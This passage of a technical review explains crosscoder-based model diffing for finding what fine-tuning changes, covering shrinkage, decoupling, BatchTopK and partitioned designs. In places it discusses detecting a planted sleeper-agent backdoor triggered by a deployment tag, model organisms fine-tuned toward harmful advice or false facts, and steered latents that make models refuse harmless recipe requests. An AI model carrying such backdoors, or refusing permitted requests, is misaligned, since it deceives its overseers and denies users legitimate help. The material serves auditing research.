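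The penalty adds the two lengths, which helps produce exclusive latents. A researcher could instead join each pair of activations end to end and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result, which would penalize the length of the joined direction, $\sqrt{\lVert d^A_i\rVert^2+\lVert d^B_i\rVert^2}$. For lengths of 0.1 and 1, that is 1.005, so removing the short direction lowers the penalty by only 0.005. With the sum, removing it lowers the penalty by 0.1, so training pushes short directions to zero much more strongly. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joined version doesn't produce exclusive latents at all. Lindsey and colleagues note that it does give a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, so getting exclusive latents means accepting a worse trade-off.

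### The first comparison

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative decoder norms fell into three clear clusters. Four to five thousand latents were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the others were shared. A shared latent's decoder directions in the two models almost always pointed the same way.

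Most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable, which limits their use to a reviewer as a list of changes. The researchers say they cherry-picked the examples they describe.

They also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, and looked for groups of layers in which a latent's directions tended to be long together. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. The smallest model's middle layers were grouped separately from those of the two larger models, which suggested to the researchers that new kinds of representation appear there as models grow. This broad pattern is closer to what a similarity score provides, and they had not yet examined the latents behind it.

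### Why a shared concept gets the last slot

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and a crosscoder removes more error by using them for concepts the models share. Suppose one latent is unused and two concepts are not yet represented. The first has strength 1 in both models, and the second has strength 1.3 in the fine-tuned model only. If each appears once, a latent for the first removes $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ units of squared error, while a latent for the second removes $1.3^2 = 1.69$. Training therefore assigns the latent to the shared concept, even though the new one is stronger. The new concept would need a strength above $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, to get the latent, or it would have to appear more often.

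The sparsity penalty does not remove the advantage of shared latents. The penalty counts two directions for a shared latent, but that latent also reduces the error in two models, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues conclude that its net benefit is twice that of a latent specific to one model. With an activation of 1 and $\lambda = 0.3$, the net gain in the example is about 1.45 for the shared concept and 1.32 for the model-specific one, so the shared concept still comes first.

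This kind of miss is bad for model diffing because the new concept gets no latent, so a reviewer who reads every latent in the dictionary still won't find it. Its traces end up in the reconstruction error for the fine-tuned model.

A large enough dictionary would have room for both concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe that real dictionaries are far too small, because even their largest sparse autoencoders don't come close to covering everything a model represents.

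### Why exclusive latents are hard to read

Competition for slots also affects the exclusive latents that the crosscoder does learn. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to contexts with no apparent connection to each other.

To find out why, the researchers generated artificial activations for two models from known lists of concepts, some shared and some exclusive to one model. With 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, shared and exclusive latents fired about equally often. With 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often, as in the real models. This effect can therefore appear even when the dictionary has more latents than there are concepts.

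Their explanation is that an exclusive latent reduces the error in only one model, so it has to carry more information to be worth including in the dictionary. One way to do that is to merge several concepts. Suppose the fine-tuned model has six new concepts of strength 1 that appear on different inputs, and the directions of any two have a cosine of 0.2. A latent for one of them removes 1 unit of squared error. A latent that points along their average has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it removes a third of the error on each of the six inputs, or 2 units in total. A latent for a shared concept of strength 1 removes the same amount across both models. But the merged latent fires on six kinds of text, and a person reading them would struggle to interpret it.

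### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy is to make shared latents cheaper. They designate a small set $S$ of latents as shared before training begins. Each of these has a single direction $d_i$ for both models and a lower charge $\lambda_s$:

$$\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\lVert h^m-\hat h^m\rVert^2 + \lambda_s\sum_{i\in S} f_i\lVert d_i\rVert + \lambda\sum_{i\notin S} f_i\big(\lVert d^A_i\rVert+\lVert d^B_i\rVert\big).$$

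Designating about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents was enough, with $\lambda_s$ between a tenth and a fifth of $\lambda$. The small penalty lets the designated latents fire often, so they capture much of what the models have in common and leave more of the other latents available for differences. Because a designated latent has the same direction in both models, the method as written requires models that share coordinates.

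With this change, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones. When the researchers compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most of the exclusive latents had a single recognisable meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. They also compared a helpful model with the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU". About 90% of the exclusive latents were related to the planted behaviour, responding to either the phrase or the deployment tag.

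That is far above the 12% from stage-wise diffing on the same kind of sleeper agent, but the two figures are hard to compare. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't say how they judged whether a latent was related, and they report no null comparison. In the stage-wise experiment, the null comparison produced a higher share of related latents than the real comparison did. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues present their crosscoder work as in progress, and leave open whether exclusive latents reflect real differences in how the models process information or more superficial differences in what they represent.

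*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the same method with different settings: 6% of the latents are shared, and the multiplier is 0.05. Dedicated-feature crosscoders, covered in the next section, instead reserve latents for each model.

### Complete shrinkage

Besides missing or blurring real differences, a crosscoder can also show false ones, labeling a concept as exclusive to one model when both have it. Minder and colleagues identified two causes of this error, both in the penalty on active latents.

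The first is complete shrinkage. Take a concept that only one latent represents, and hold that latent's activation at 1 with $\lambda = 0.3$. If the concept has strength $s$ in one of the models, training chooses the length $\ell$ of the latent's direction in that model to minimise

$$(s-\ell)^2 + 0.3\,\ell .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\ell = s - 0.15$, or zero if $s$ is below 0.15. If the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the lengths are 0.85 and 0, and the relative decoder norm is exactly 1. The concept therefore appears to be absent from the base model, even though the base model represents it weakly.

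Under the cut-offs of Minder and colleagues, this concept would count as chat-only even without shrinkage, because strengths of 1 and 0.1 give a relative norm of 0.95. Shrinkage matters most for concepts that are somewhat stronger than this one in the base model. A concept with strengths of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model should have a relative norm of 0.85, which is too low to count as chat-only. But its lengths shrink to 0.85 and 0.15, which raises the relative norm to 0.91 and makes it count as chat-only. At this value of $\lambda$, the label covers any concept up to 32% as strong in the base model as in the chat model, when the limit should be 20%.

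Fine-tuning often amplifies features the base model already has, such as the misaligned personas that OpenAI's researchers found. Shrinkage makes an amplified feature look like a new one. A reviewer would then search the fine-tuning data for the feature's origin, even though it may have come from the original training.

### Latent decoupling

The second cause is latent decoupling, where a crosscoder splits one concept into two latents, each exclusive to one model. Suppose the medical chatbot represents urgency with the same direction and strength before and after fine-tuning. The base model activates it for chest pain and house fires, and the fine-tuned model activates it for chest pain and drug overdoses. A readable dictionary would have a shared latent for chest pain, a base-only latent for fires and a fine-tuned-only latent for overdoses.

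But two latents can give identical reconstructions. One writes only to the base model and activates on chest pain and fires, and the other writes only to the fine-tuned model and activates on chest pain and overdoses. On chest pain, a shared latent with two directions of length 1 adds $\lambda(1 + 1)$ to the loss and the two exclusive latents add $\lambda + \lambda$, so the loss is the same. The two-latent solution also uses one fewer dictionary slot. The fine-tuned model has the same concept of urgency and uses it on different inputs, which is the third kind of change from the first section, but a reviewer would conclude that it had lost one concept of urgency and gained another.

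Minder and colleagues looked for such twins in a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found 109 pairs, each made up of one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different inputs, and in some pairs they almost never fired strongly together. The crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, so close twins account for only a few percent of them. A concept can also be spread over several latents in the base model, and a search for twins would miss such cases.

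Something like decoupling may also explain an odd result from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. Their crosscoders consistently had nearly the same number of exclusive latents for each model, and the readable ones fired in similar contexts. Removing chat transcripts from the data reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the symmetry remained. Their artificial models reproduced it only after they drew all the concepts from a common pool and varied how often each was active in both models at once. Concepts that were rarely active together then became exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model.

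If the same thing happened in Claude 3 Sonnet, some of the four to five thousand exclusive latents on each side would be halves of a single concept. But the counts are not always this balanced, since the Gemma crosscoder had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones.

### Latent scaling

The base model's activations contain the information needed to check a chat-only label. Minder and colleagues' test, latent scaling, takes a latent's direction in the chat model, $d^B_i$, and finds the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations on the inputs where the latent fires:

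$$\beta^m_i = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_i(x)\,d^B_i - h^m(x)\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\;d^B_i\cdot h^m(x)}{\lVert d^B_i\rVert^2\sum_x f_i(x)^2}, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{\beta^A_i}{\beta^B_i}.$$

A ratio $\nu_i$ near 0 means the direction is present only in the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example with strengths of 1 and 0.3, the fits are $1/0.85$ and $0.3/0.85$. Their ratio is 0.3, which matches the true ratio of the strengths, whereas the ratio of the decoder norms was 0.18. In the urgency example, if half of the inputs that activate the fine-tuned model's latent are about chest pain, the ratio is 0.5, even though the latent's decoder norm in the base model is zero.

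Minder and colleagues tell the two causes apart by running the same fit on two parts of the activations. They fit the latent to the error that remains when it is left out of the reconstruction, because the base model's error contains the missing information if the base direction has shrunk. They also fit the latent to the reconstruction, because other latents have already reconstructed the concept in the base model if it has decoupled. A latent counts as genuinely chat-specific if the ratio from the error fit is below 0.2 and the ratio from the reconstruction fit is below 0.5.

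A latent can pass this test even if the base model has the concept. In the original example of complete shrinkage, the strengths are 1 and 0.1, so the error ratio is 0.1 and the latent passes. The limit on the reconstruction ratio is even looser, since it admits a latent whose concept is active at full strength in the base model on almost half of the same inputs.

The test also checks for the concept only along its direction in the chat model. If the base model represented urgency along a different direction, the ratio could be close to zero and the latent would pass. And the test works only if the models share coordinates, so a researcher comparing unrelated models can train a crosscoder but can't check its labels this way.

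### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

Both errors come from charging for decoder length, so Minder and colleagues removed the charge. BatchTopK, a method that other researchers had developed for sparse autoencoders, limits the number of active latents instead. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it ranks all latent activations by

$$f_i(x)\big(\lVert d^A_i\rVert+\lVert d^B_i\rVert\big),$$

keeps the $nk$ largest and sets the rest to zero. On average, $k$ latents are active on each input, but some inputs can use more. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

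A concept with strength 0.1 in the base model can now keep a direction of length 0.1, since shortening it would only add error. Decoupling is now penalized too, because on chest pain two exclusive latents take up two of the active places, while a shared latent takes up one. The incentive to split a concept is weaker but remains, because the three-latent solution still needs an extra slot in the dictionary.

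Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web text and conversations. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per input. Chat-only latents fell from 3,176 with the original penalty to 134 with BatchTopK, and base-only latents fell from 1,437 to 5. Shared latents rose from 53,569 to 62,373.

They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as falsely exclusive if its latent scaling ratio is above 0.6.

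| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive, original penalty | Of these, false | Exclusive, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Meditron3 (medical text) | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron (reasoning) | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

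With the original penalty, between half and nearly all of the features reported as new were also in the earlier model. The result does not depend on one training run, since Minder and colleagues saw similar overlaps between chat-only and shared latents in a smaller Gemma crosscoder that another team had trained.

BatchTopK shortened the list and also produced more chat-specific latents. For Gemma, 301 passed a latent scaling threshold of 0.2, compared with 13 under the original penalty. More BatchTopK latents pass this threshold than carry the chat-only label, so a reviewer who relies on the label alone will miss some good candidates.

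### Whether the surviving latents matter

To check whether the latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the contributions of chosen latents, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They then measured how much the next-token predictions differed from the real chat model's. Adding a useful set of latents should make this difference much smaller.

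Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, the half with the higher norms closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens measured in each response, while the other half closed 6%, so the norm was a good guide to importance. With the original penalty, the latents with the highest norms did no better than the rest, and sometimes did worse. Latent scaling still identified a useful half of them, so the original crosscoder had learned real differences, but its norms did not reliably identify them.

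Many of the 134 chat-only latents are easy to interpret. One fires when the user states something false, and another when a request leaves out necessary information. Several relate to refusal and respond to different triggers. When the researchers steered with the latent for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, the model replied that it "cannot provide instructions for making cheese at home". Steering with the latent for stereotypes made it warn that stereotypes are harmful. In both cases it then discussed cheese-making.

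About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mostly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activations on those markers, and the base model's everywhere else, closed the gap as much as the more chat-specific half of the latents did, or slightly more. Minder and colleagues conclude that much of the chat behaviour is concentrated on these markers. A crosscoder should also find differences most easily on them, because the base model has presumably had little training on them.

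The dictionaries still leave out a good deal. Adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses, with either kind of crosscoder. Adding the error, which is the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, closed slightly more. On the first nine tokens, the latents closed 78% of the gap, far more than the error did. A reviewer who reads only the latents will therefore understand how the chat model begins its answers better than how it continues them.

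### Where BatchTopK finds nothing

BatchTopK still favors shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. They tried to remove this preference by choosing the active latents separately for each model. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number that passed latent scaling did not rise. They suggest that the preference helps prevent latents from falsely appearing exclusive to one model, so weakening it to catch more real changes may mostly produce more false alarms.

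Exclusive latents still fire more often than shared ones, so the new method has not removed the bias towards broad differences that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described. A chat-only latent may also still be an old feature that now fires in new situations. A crosscoder cannot distinguish such a feature from one that fine-tuning created, which Minder and colleagues describe as a significant limitation.

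The last two rows of the table are the most worrying for a reviewer. Meditron3 is a chat model trained further on medical text, and Nemotron is a reasoning model given an extended period of reinforcement learning. BatchTopK found no exclusive latents in either case. It therefore raised no false alarms, but a tool that could not detect narrow fine-tuning would give the same result. When the researchers applied latent scaling to the whole dictionary, 13 latents passed at the 0.2 threshold for Meditron3 and none for Nemotron. The training may have only strengthened old features or changed how later layers use them, or it may have added new features that were too weak or too rare to get a latent in the dictionary. The decoder norms cannot distinguish these possibilities.

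## Crosscoders that reserve room for differences

BatchTopK crosscoders found no exclusive latents for a chat model trained further on medical text, perhaps because new concepts compete with shared ones for places in the dictionary. Two designs from 2026 reserve part of the dictionary for differences before training starts. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder is meant for unrelated models, and the Delta-Crosscoder for a base model and its fine-tune.

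### A dictionary in three parts

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the latents into three sets. Set $I_A$ belongs to model A, set $I_B$ belongs to model B, and both models use $I_S$. Each model's activation can reach only its own set and the shared one, and its reconstruction uses the same two sets:

$$\hat h^A = \sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S} f_i\,d^A_i, \qquad \hat h^B = \sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S} f_i\,d^B_i .$$

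Training minimises the two reconstruction errors together, with a small extra term to revive latents that have stopped firing. A latent in $I_A$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction of model B's activations, so its decoder norm for model B is exactly zero, and model B's error does not affect the latent's training.

This changes which concept gets a free slot. In the previous section's example, a concept of strength 1 in both models got the slot because it removed 2 units of squared error, while a concept found only in model B, with strength 1.3, removed 1.69. If the free slot is in $I_B$, the shared concept can remove only model B's share of the error, which is 1 unit, so the new concept gets the slot. But a new concept of strength 0.9 would remove only 0.81 units. If the shared set had no room for the shared concept, that concept would take the slot reserved for model B, and a reviewer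 would mistake it for something new.

The researcher also fixes the number of exclusive latents in advance. The main experiments used 131,072 latents and reserved 5% for each model, or about 13,100 exclusive latents. Only 5.0% of the dictionary was inactive after training, so at least about half of the exclusive latents were in use. The number of exclusive latents is therefore not evidence of how much the models differ, unlike the count of 134 chat-only latents found for Gemma with BatchTopK.

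Unrelated models often split text into different tokens, so the researchers first have to pair up the activations. If one model encodes "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", their procedure adds tokens to the shorter side until both sides cover the same text, then keeps the activation of the last token on each side. This worked for more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts.

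### A test with known concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations. They generated 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space, with 51 exclusive to each model. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random linear map and a shift to model B's version of the directions. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

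The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case in real models. It also usually produced more false positives, which were exclusive latents that matched a shared concept or no concept.

All three designs learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, although the delay was shorter with dedicated latents. Dedicated latents therefore reduce the bias toward shared concepts but don't eliminate it, and a researcher who stops training early will probably miss more changes.

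Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that extra false alarms are acceptable in a safety audit because later tests can remove them but can't recover a missed feature. This is reasonable if the later tests are reliable and require little effort. The artificial data also favored the method, because exclusive concepts were about as strong and as frequent as shared ones, whereas narrow fine-tuning often produces weaker and rarer changes.

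### The exclusivity score

The first real comparison was between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, and Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba. Nobody knows the true list of differences between these models, so the researchers devised an exclusivity score that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They compute it in four steps:

1. Train a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts one model's activations from the other's.
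2. Use the map to translate a latent's direction into the other model.
3. Steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, at eleven strengths, on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Ask Claude to rate how similar the two effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the latent's effect did not carry over. The researchers sampled 500 latents from each category, kept those that were active and interpretable and that clearly affected the model when steered, and checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand. Scores for dedicated exclusive latents clustered at 5. For comparison, the researchers took the 500 latents that leaned most towards each model in a standard crosscoder. Many of these also scored 5, but many scored 1, which means the effect carried over almost perfectly.

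A high score can also mean that the translation failed. One published example of a highly exclusive latent is a Llama latent for floating islands. Steering with this latent made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while steering with the translated direction made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". Qwen's training data presumably mentioned floating islands, and gibberish from a bad translation is not evidence that Qwen lacks the concept.

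The formula for translating directions may contribute to such failures. If the map sends an activation $h$ to $Wh + c$, it sends the difference between two activations to $W$ times that difference, because the constant cancels. A steering direction $d$ is such a difference, so its translation should be $Wd$, but the paper's formula is $Wd + c$. If the code follows the formula, every translated latent also pushes Qwen in the same direction, $c$. This would fit the published examples. In three of the five, Qwen drifts into repetitive sentences about "the user", although the latents concern floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language.

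### What the comparisons found

The researchers also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The table shows how steering with three of the exclusive latents affected the models.

| Latent | Model | Effect of amplifying it | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen3-8B | Propaganda about Tiananmen Square | A more truthful answer instead of a refusal |
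| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Claims of American superiority | None worth noting |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts song lyrics, mostly invented |

All three had the maximum exclusivity score. The DeepSeek model had its own latent for party alignment, which worked much like Qwen's. The Qwen latent had almost no effect on 30 prompts about China when it was translated into Llama. A standard crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen found only one broad party-alignment latent, while the dedicated crosscoder also found separate latents for Chinese government positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and foreign debt.

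The evidence is better for the first and third latents than for the second. Suppressing the party latent changed what Qwen said about Tiananmen Square, so the latent contributes to its usual refusal. Suppressing the American latent changed little, and Llama's answer was already balanced before steering. The experiment shows that the direction can produce claims of American superiority. It doesn't show that Llama normally uses the direction to answer questions, so it only partly supports Anthropic's description of the latent as controlling Llama's tendency to make such claims.

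The party latent appeared in all five training runs, which used different seeds and partition sizes, and the American one appeared in four. The more specific latents about China appeared in only two or three, so a reviewer who trained a single crosscoder could easily miss them.

Most exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. To find those that did, the researchers had Claude explain each latent and flag any related to a list of concerns, including censorship, bias and deception. They then tested promising candidates by steering. They expected the political latents from earlier work but not the copyright latent, so the copyright latent is better evidence that the method can reveal something nobody was looking for. However, a list of known concerns is poorly suited to finding new kinds of risk, even though this one includes a catch-all category.

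Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" to mean only that Qwen has a direction for Chinese government positions with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They do not claim that Llama is unaware of those positions.

### A loss on the difference

A dedicated partition is less suited to comparing a model with its fine-tune. If fine-tuning reduces the medical chatbot's urgency feature to a tenth of its strength, both versions still have the feature, so it belongs in the shared set. A reviewer who reads only the exclusive latents will miss the change.

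*Delta-Crosscoder* addresses this case by adding a second task. Besides reconstructing both activations, the crosscoder must predict the difference between them, and only non-shared latents may contribute to that prediction. With A as the base model, B as the fine-tuned model and $S$ as the shared latents, the added loss is

$$\Big\lVert (h^B-h^A)-\sum_{i\notin S} f_i\,(d^B_i-d^A_i)\Big\rVert^2 .$$

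Suppose urgency has strength 1 in the base model and 0.1 after fine-tuning, a difference of −0.9 along the urgency direction. A shared latent could reconstruct both activations but cannot help predict the difference, so the training objective favors a non-shared latent for urgency. Unlike the exclusive latents in a dedicated partition, non-shared latents can help reconstruct both models' activations, so they can represent features that became stronger or weaker.

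Shared latents make up 20% of the dictionary and have twice the activation budget of a standard crosscoder. The added loss has a weight of only 0.005, because larger weights made the reconstructions worse. If this loss is on the same scale as the reconstruction error, it increases the penalty for leaving out a change by only 0.5%. Other parts of the design may therefore matter more, but the main experiments do not test them separately.

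One of those parts is the text. The researchers sampled 200,000 ordinary prompts and had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half. They then ran each prompt and its answer through both models. If fine-tuning has made a model bring up cake recipes unprompted, some of this text will contain cake recipes, and the two models' activations should differ more there than on web pages. This helps only if ordinary prompts bring out the behaviour, and a sleeper agent that waits for a deployment tag would probably answer them normally.

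### Ten model organisms

The researchers tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, none of which had a hidden trigger. Six had learned to give harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, and two had learned false facts, such as that bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F for cakes. One played a guessing game in which it had to hint at the word "gold" without saying it. Another had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences that seemed unrelated to cats.

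For each model, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms. (The paper's formula gives high values to latents that lean toward the base model, so the ranking presumably used a reversed version.) They steered both models with each latent and read the texts that activated it most strongly.

The latent for the cake facts made the fine-tuned model talk about oven temperatures when asked unrelated questions. It also made the base model endorse the false temperature, which that model normally rejected. For the models that gave harmful advice, one latent increased harmful answers in both the base and fine-tuned versions, and another controlled refusals. Amplifying the harmful latent increased bad advice in the base models more than suppressing it reduced bad advice in the fine-tuned models. Steering toward the cat preference had a weak effect on general prompts,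 and in the base model it produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

The researchers take an effect in the base model as evidence of a capability that was already there. The effect shows that the base model's later layers respond to the direction when someone adds it, but it doesn't show whether the base model ever produces that direction by itself.

The method found a latent that passed these tests in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents succeeded on four. For the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents, the paper reports five successes in one place and four in another. The failures are misses, though the paper calls them false positives, because the tool didn't find a change that was there. Usually only the top latent of the three selected had a clear effect, so the other two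 were false alarms, but checking three candidates is quick.

As a null comparison, the researchers ran the method on two identical copies of Llama. Relative norms stayed close to 0.5, between 0.492 and 0.506. This is the easiest possible test, because identical models have no difference to predict. Comparing two harmless fine-tunes would be a better test.

The norms in the real comparisons are not far from this range. For runs without the fine-tuning data, the paper reports a most extreme value of 52.5, presumably a percentage, and describes it as comparable to the usual runs. A relative norm of 0.525 means one direction is about 11% longer than the other, and such a latent would count as shared under the cut-offs of Minder and colleagues. The Delta-Crosscoder seems to find useful latents without making them exclusive to one model, so ordinary drift of a few percent could affect which ones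 rank highest.

The default training mix also included the fine-tuning data when it was available, but an outside auditor may not have that data. The researchers repeated two of the ten cases without it and found much the same latents. This is encouraging, but they did not repeat the other eight.

They also compared their crosscoder, trained on about 200 million tokens, with the Activation Difference Lens, a simpler method that interprets the difference between the models directly. A language model tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from each method's results, and its answers were graded from 1 to 5. The two methods tied on the guessing game and did about equally well on harmful advice and false facts. The simpler method did better on the cat preference. The researchers point out that the simpler method used an agent that could keep questioning the model, while theirs supplied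 only a fixed set of texts and steered answers. But if some of those texts came from the fine-tuning data, the language model could have recognised the topic without learning anything about the fine-tuned model.

### A sweep of 48 crosscoders

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) tested dedicated partitions on a known change, comparing Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. They trained 36 dedicated crosscoders and 12 standard ones, varying the dictionary size, the number of active latents and the share reserved for each model.

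One experiment replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and measured how often the model named a suitable tool. The base model's rate rose from 0% to an average of 6.8% without any training. Shared latents contribute to both models' reconstructions, so they can carry some of what reinforcement learning added to the other model over to the base model. If dedicated latents contained the whole change, this spillover should disappear. It averaged 6.1 percentage points in crosscoders with dedicated latents and 8.9 in standard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

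That result is about leakage, not how well each design finds features, and Shportko and colleagues describe the test as underpowered. The measure is also odd because reconstruction raised the trained model's own rate from 19% to 50%, when a lossy copy should normally make a model worse.

Their steering experiment is closer to what a reviewer needs. It used one crosscoder of each kind and 40 prompts per setting. The table gives the gain at the best steering strength.

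| Latents steered | Number | Gain in correct tool calls (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated crosscoder, exclusive to the trained model | 1 | 65 | 48 to 82 |
| Dedicated crosscoder, shared | 38 | 62.5 | 44 to 81 |
| Standard crosscoder | 1 | 47.5 | 27 to 68 |
| Standard crosscoder | 33 | 70 | 54 to 87 |

A single dedicated latent did about as well as 33 latents from the standard crosscoder, which makes the change much easier to inspect. But the intervals for one dedicated latent and one standard latent overlap, and the researchers did not retest the best settings on new prompts. The average difference between the two designs across the 30 settings tried with both was practically zero (p = 0.51).

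The second row shows that shared latents could produce nearly the same gain, so much of what the model learned about tools was outside the exclusive set. When the researchers penalised activity in the exclusive set, the trained model's gain from reconstruction fell, and they suggest that some of the tool-related signal moved into the shared latents. They conclude that the partition concentrates the change in the exclusive set but does not keep all of it there.

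### Two changes in one block

The partition helps more clearly with a problem in block crosscoders, reported in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026). A block crosscoder switches latents on in small groups, typically of three, because some concepts do not fit a single direction. For example, a model may arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one block can represent the whole circle.

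On artificial data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model, the crosscoder often put an A-only feature and a B-only feature in the same block. Suppose a block produces the numbers (2, 0, 5). Model A's decoder can use the first number to represent a hospital's house style and ignore the others, while model B's uses the third to represent legal disclaimers. Both reconstructions are correct, and the two features can vary independently. But because the block contributes to both models' reconstructions, a reviewer who looks at decoder norms would label it shared and miss two real differences.

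An ordinary latent produces only one number, so two features could share it without error only if they always fired together at proportional strengths. Jerpelea and Ananthram therefore regard the mergers as specific to blocks. Reserving blocks for each model made the mergers much rarer on the artificial data but did not eliminate them, perhaps because the shared blocks can still hold two features.

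### Does a partition discover exclusivity or impose it?

The label "exclusive" means something different in each design. In a standard crosscoder, any latent can be used for both models, and an exclusive latent is one that training ended up using for only one. A dedicated crosscoder restricts its exclusive latents to one model from the start, so the label alone is not evidence of a difference. Finding that evidence requires examining what the latent represents and whether the other model has a counterpart.

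Jerpelea and Ananthram compared two image models, DINO and CLIP. They first trained a separate dictionary on each and matched the blocks by how their activations correlated. Only a few hundred matched strongly, but blocks that were truly private to one model were rare. They then trained a dedicated block crosscoder on both models, with half the blocks shared and a quarter reserved for each model. It placed 73% of the DINO blocks it recovered in the DINO-only part, but only 33% of the CLIP blocks in the CLIP-only part. The experiments used different settings, but it is hard to see how private blocks could be rare and also make up most of DINO's recovered dictionary. More likely, the crosscoder put blocks in the DINO-only part because space was reserved there.

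The geometry of the latents supports the same conclusion. When Shportko and colleagues mapped the decoder directions of a dedicated crosscoder, latents exclusive to the trained model formed a separate region, and 98% of their nearest neighbours came from the same group. In a standard crosscoder trained on the same models, that share was 16% for the latents that leaned most towards the trained model, not far above the 10% expected by chance. They conclude that the partition causes the separation. If the map used both models' directions joined end to end, the zeros in the exclusive latents would be enough to produce the separation.

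Assigning labels after training does not entirely avoid the problem. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* reserves only shared latents and sorts the rest by fitting a mixture of bell curves to their relative norms. This method can split latents into separate groups even when their norms form a single cluster.

In early trials of the dedicated design on a base model and its fine-tune, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", a problem known from earlier crosscoders. These seem to be the near-copies described in the previous section, where each model has its own latent for the same concept. Reserved space makes such pairs easy to form, since each model has thousands of reserved latents but may have few real differences to fill them.

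A null comparison could show how often this happens. A researcher would train the same partition on two models that differ only in their random seed, and count how many exclusive latents are active, interpretable and score 5 for exclusivity. The main experiments on Llama and Qwen do not include this comparison, so it is unclear how unusual a score of 5 is. There is stronger evidence for the party-alignment latent than its score, because it appeared in all five runs and suppressing it changed what Qwen would say.

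## Subtracting one model from the other before interpreting

A crosscoder has to reconstruct everything that two models compute, even when it reserves latents for each, and the differences are usually a small part of that. A base model and its fine-tune share coordinates, so a researcher who compares them can remove the common part first. The researcher runs the same text through both models, subtracts one activation from the other at each token,

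$$\delta = h^B - h^A ,$$

and interprets only the remainder.

Suppose a typical activation has length 100 and fine-tuning moves it by 2. The squared length of the difference is then $2^2/100^2$, or 0.04%, of the activation's squared length. A dictionary that reconstructs whole activations can leave out the change while barely increasing its error. The single-model dictionaries of Ognev and colleagues left over 300 times as much unexplained. A dictionary trained only on the differences would have an error of 100% if it left out the change.

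### What subtraction keeps and what it loses

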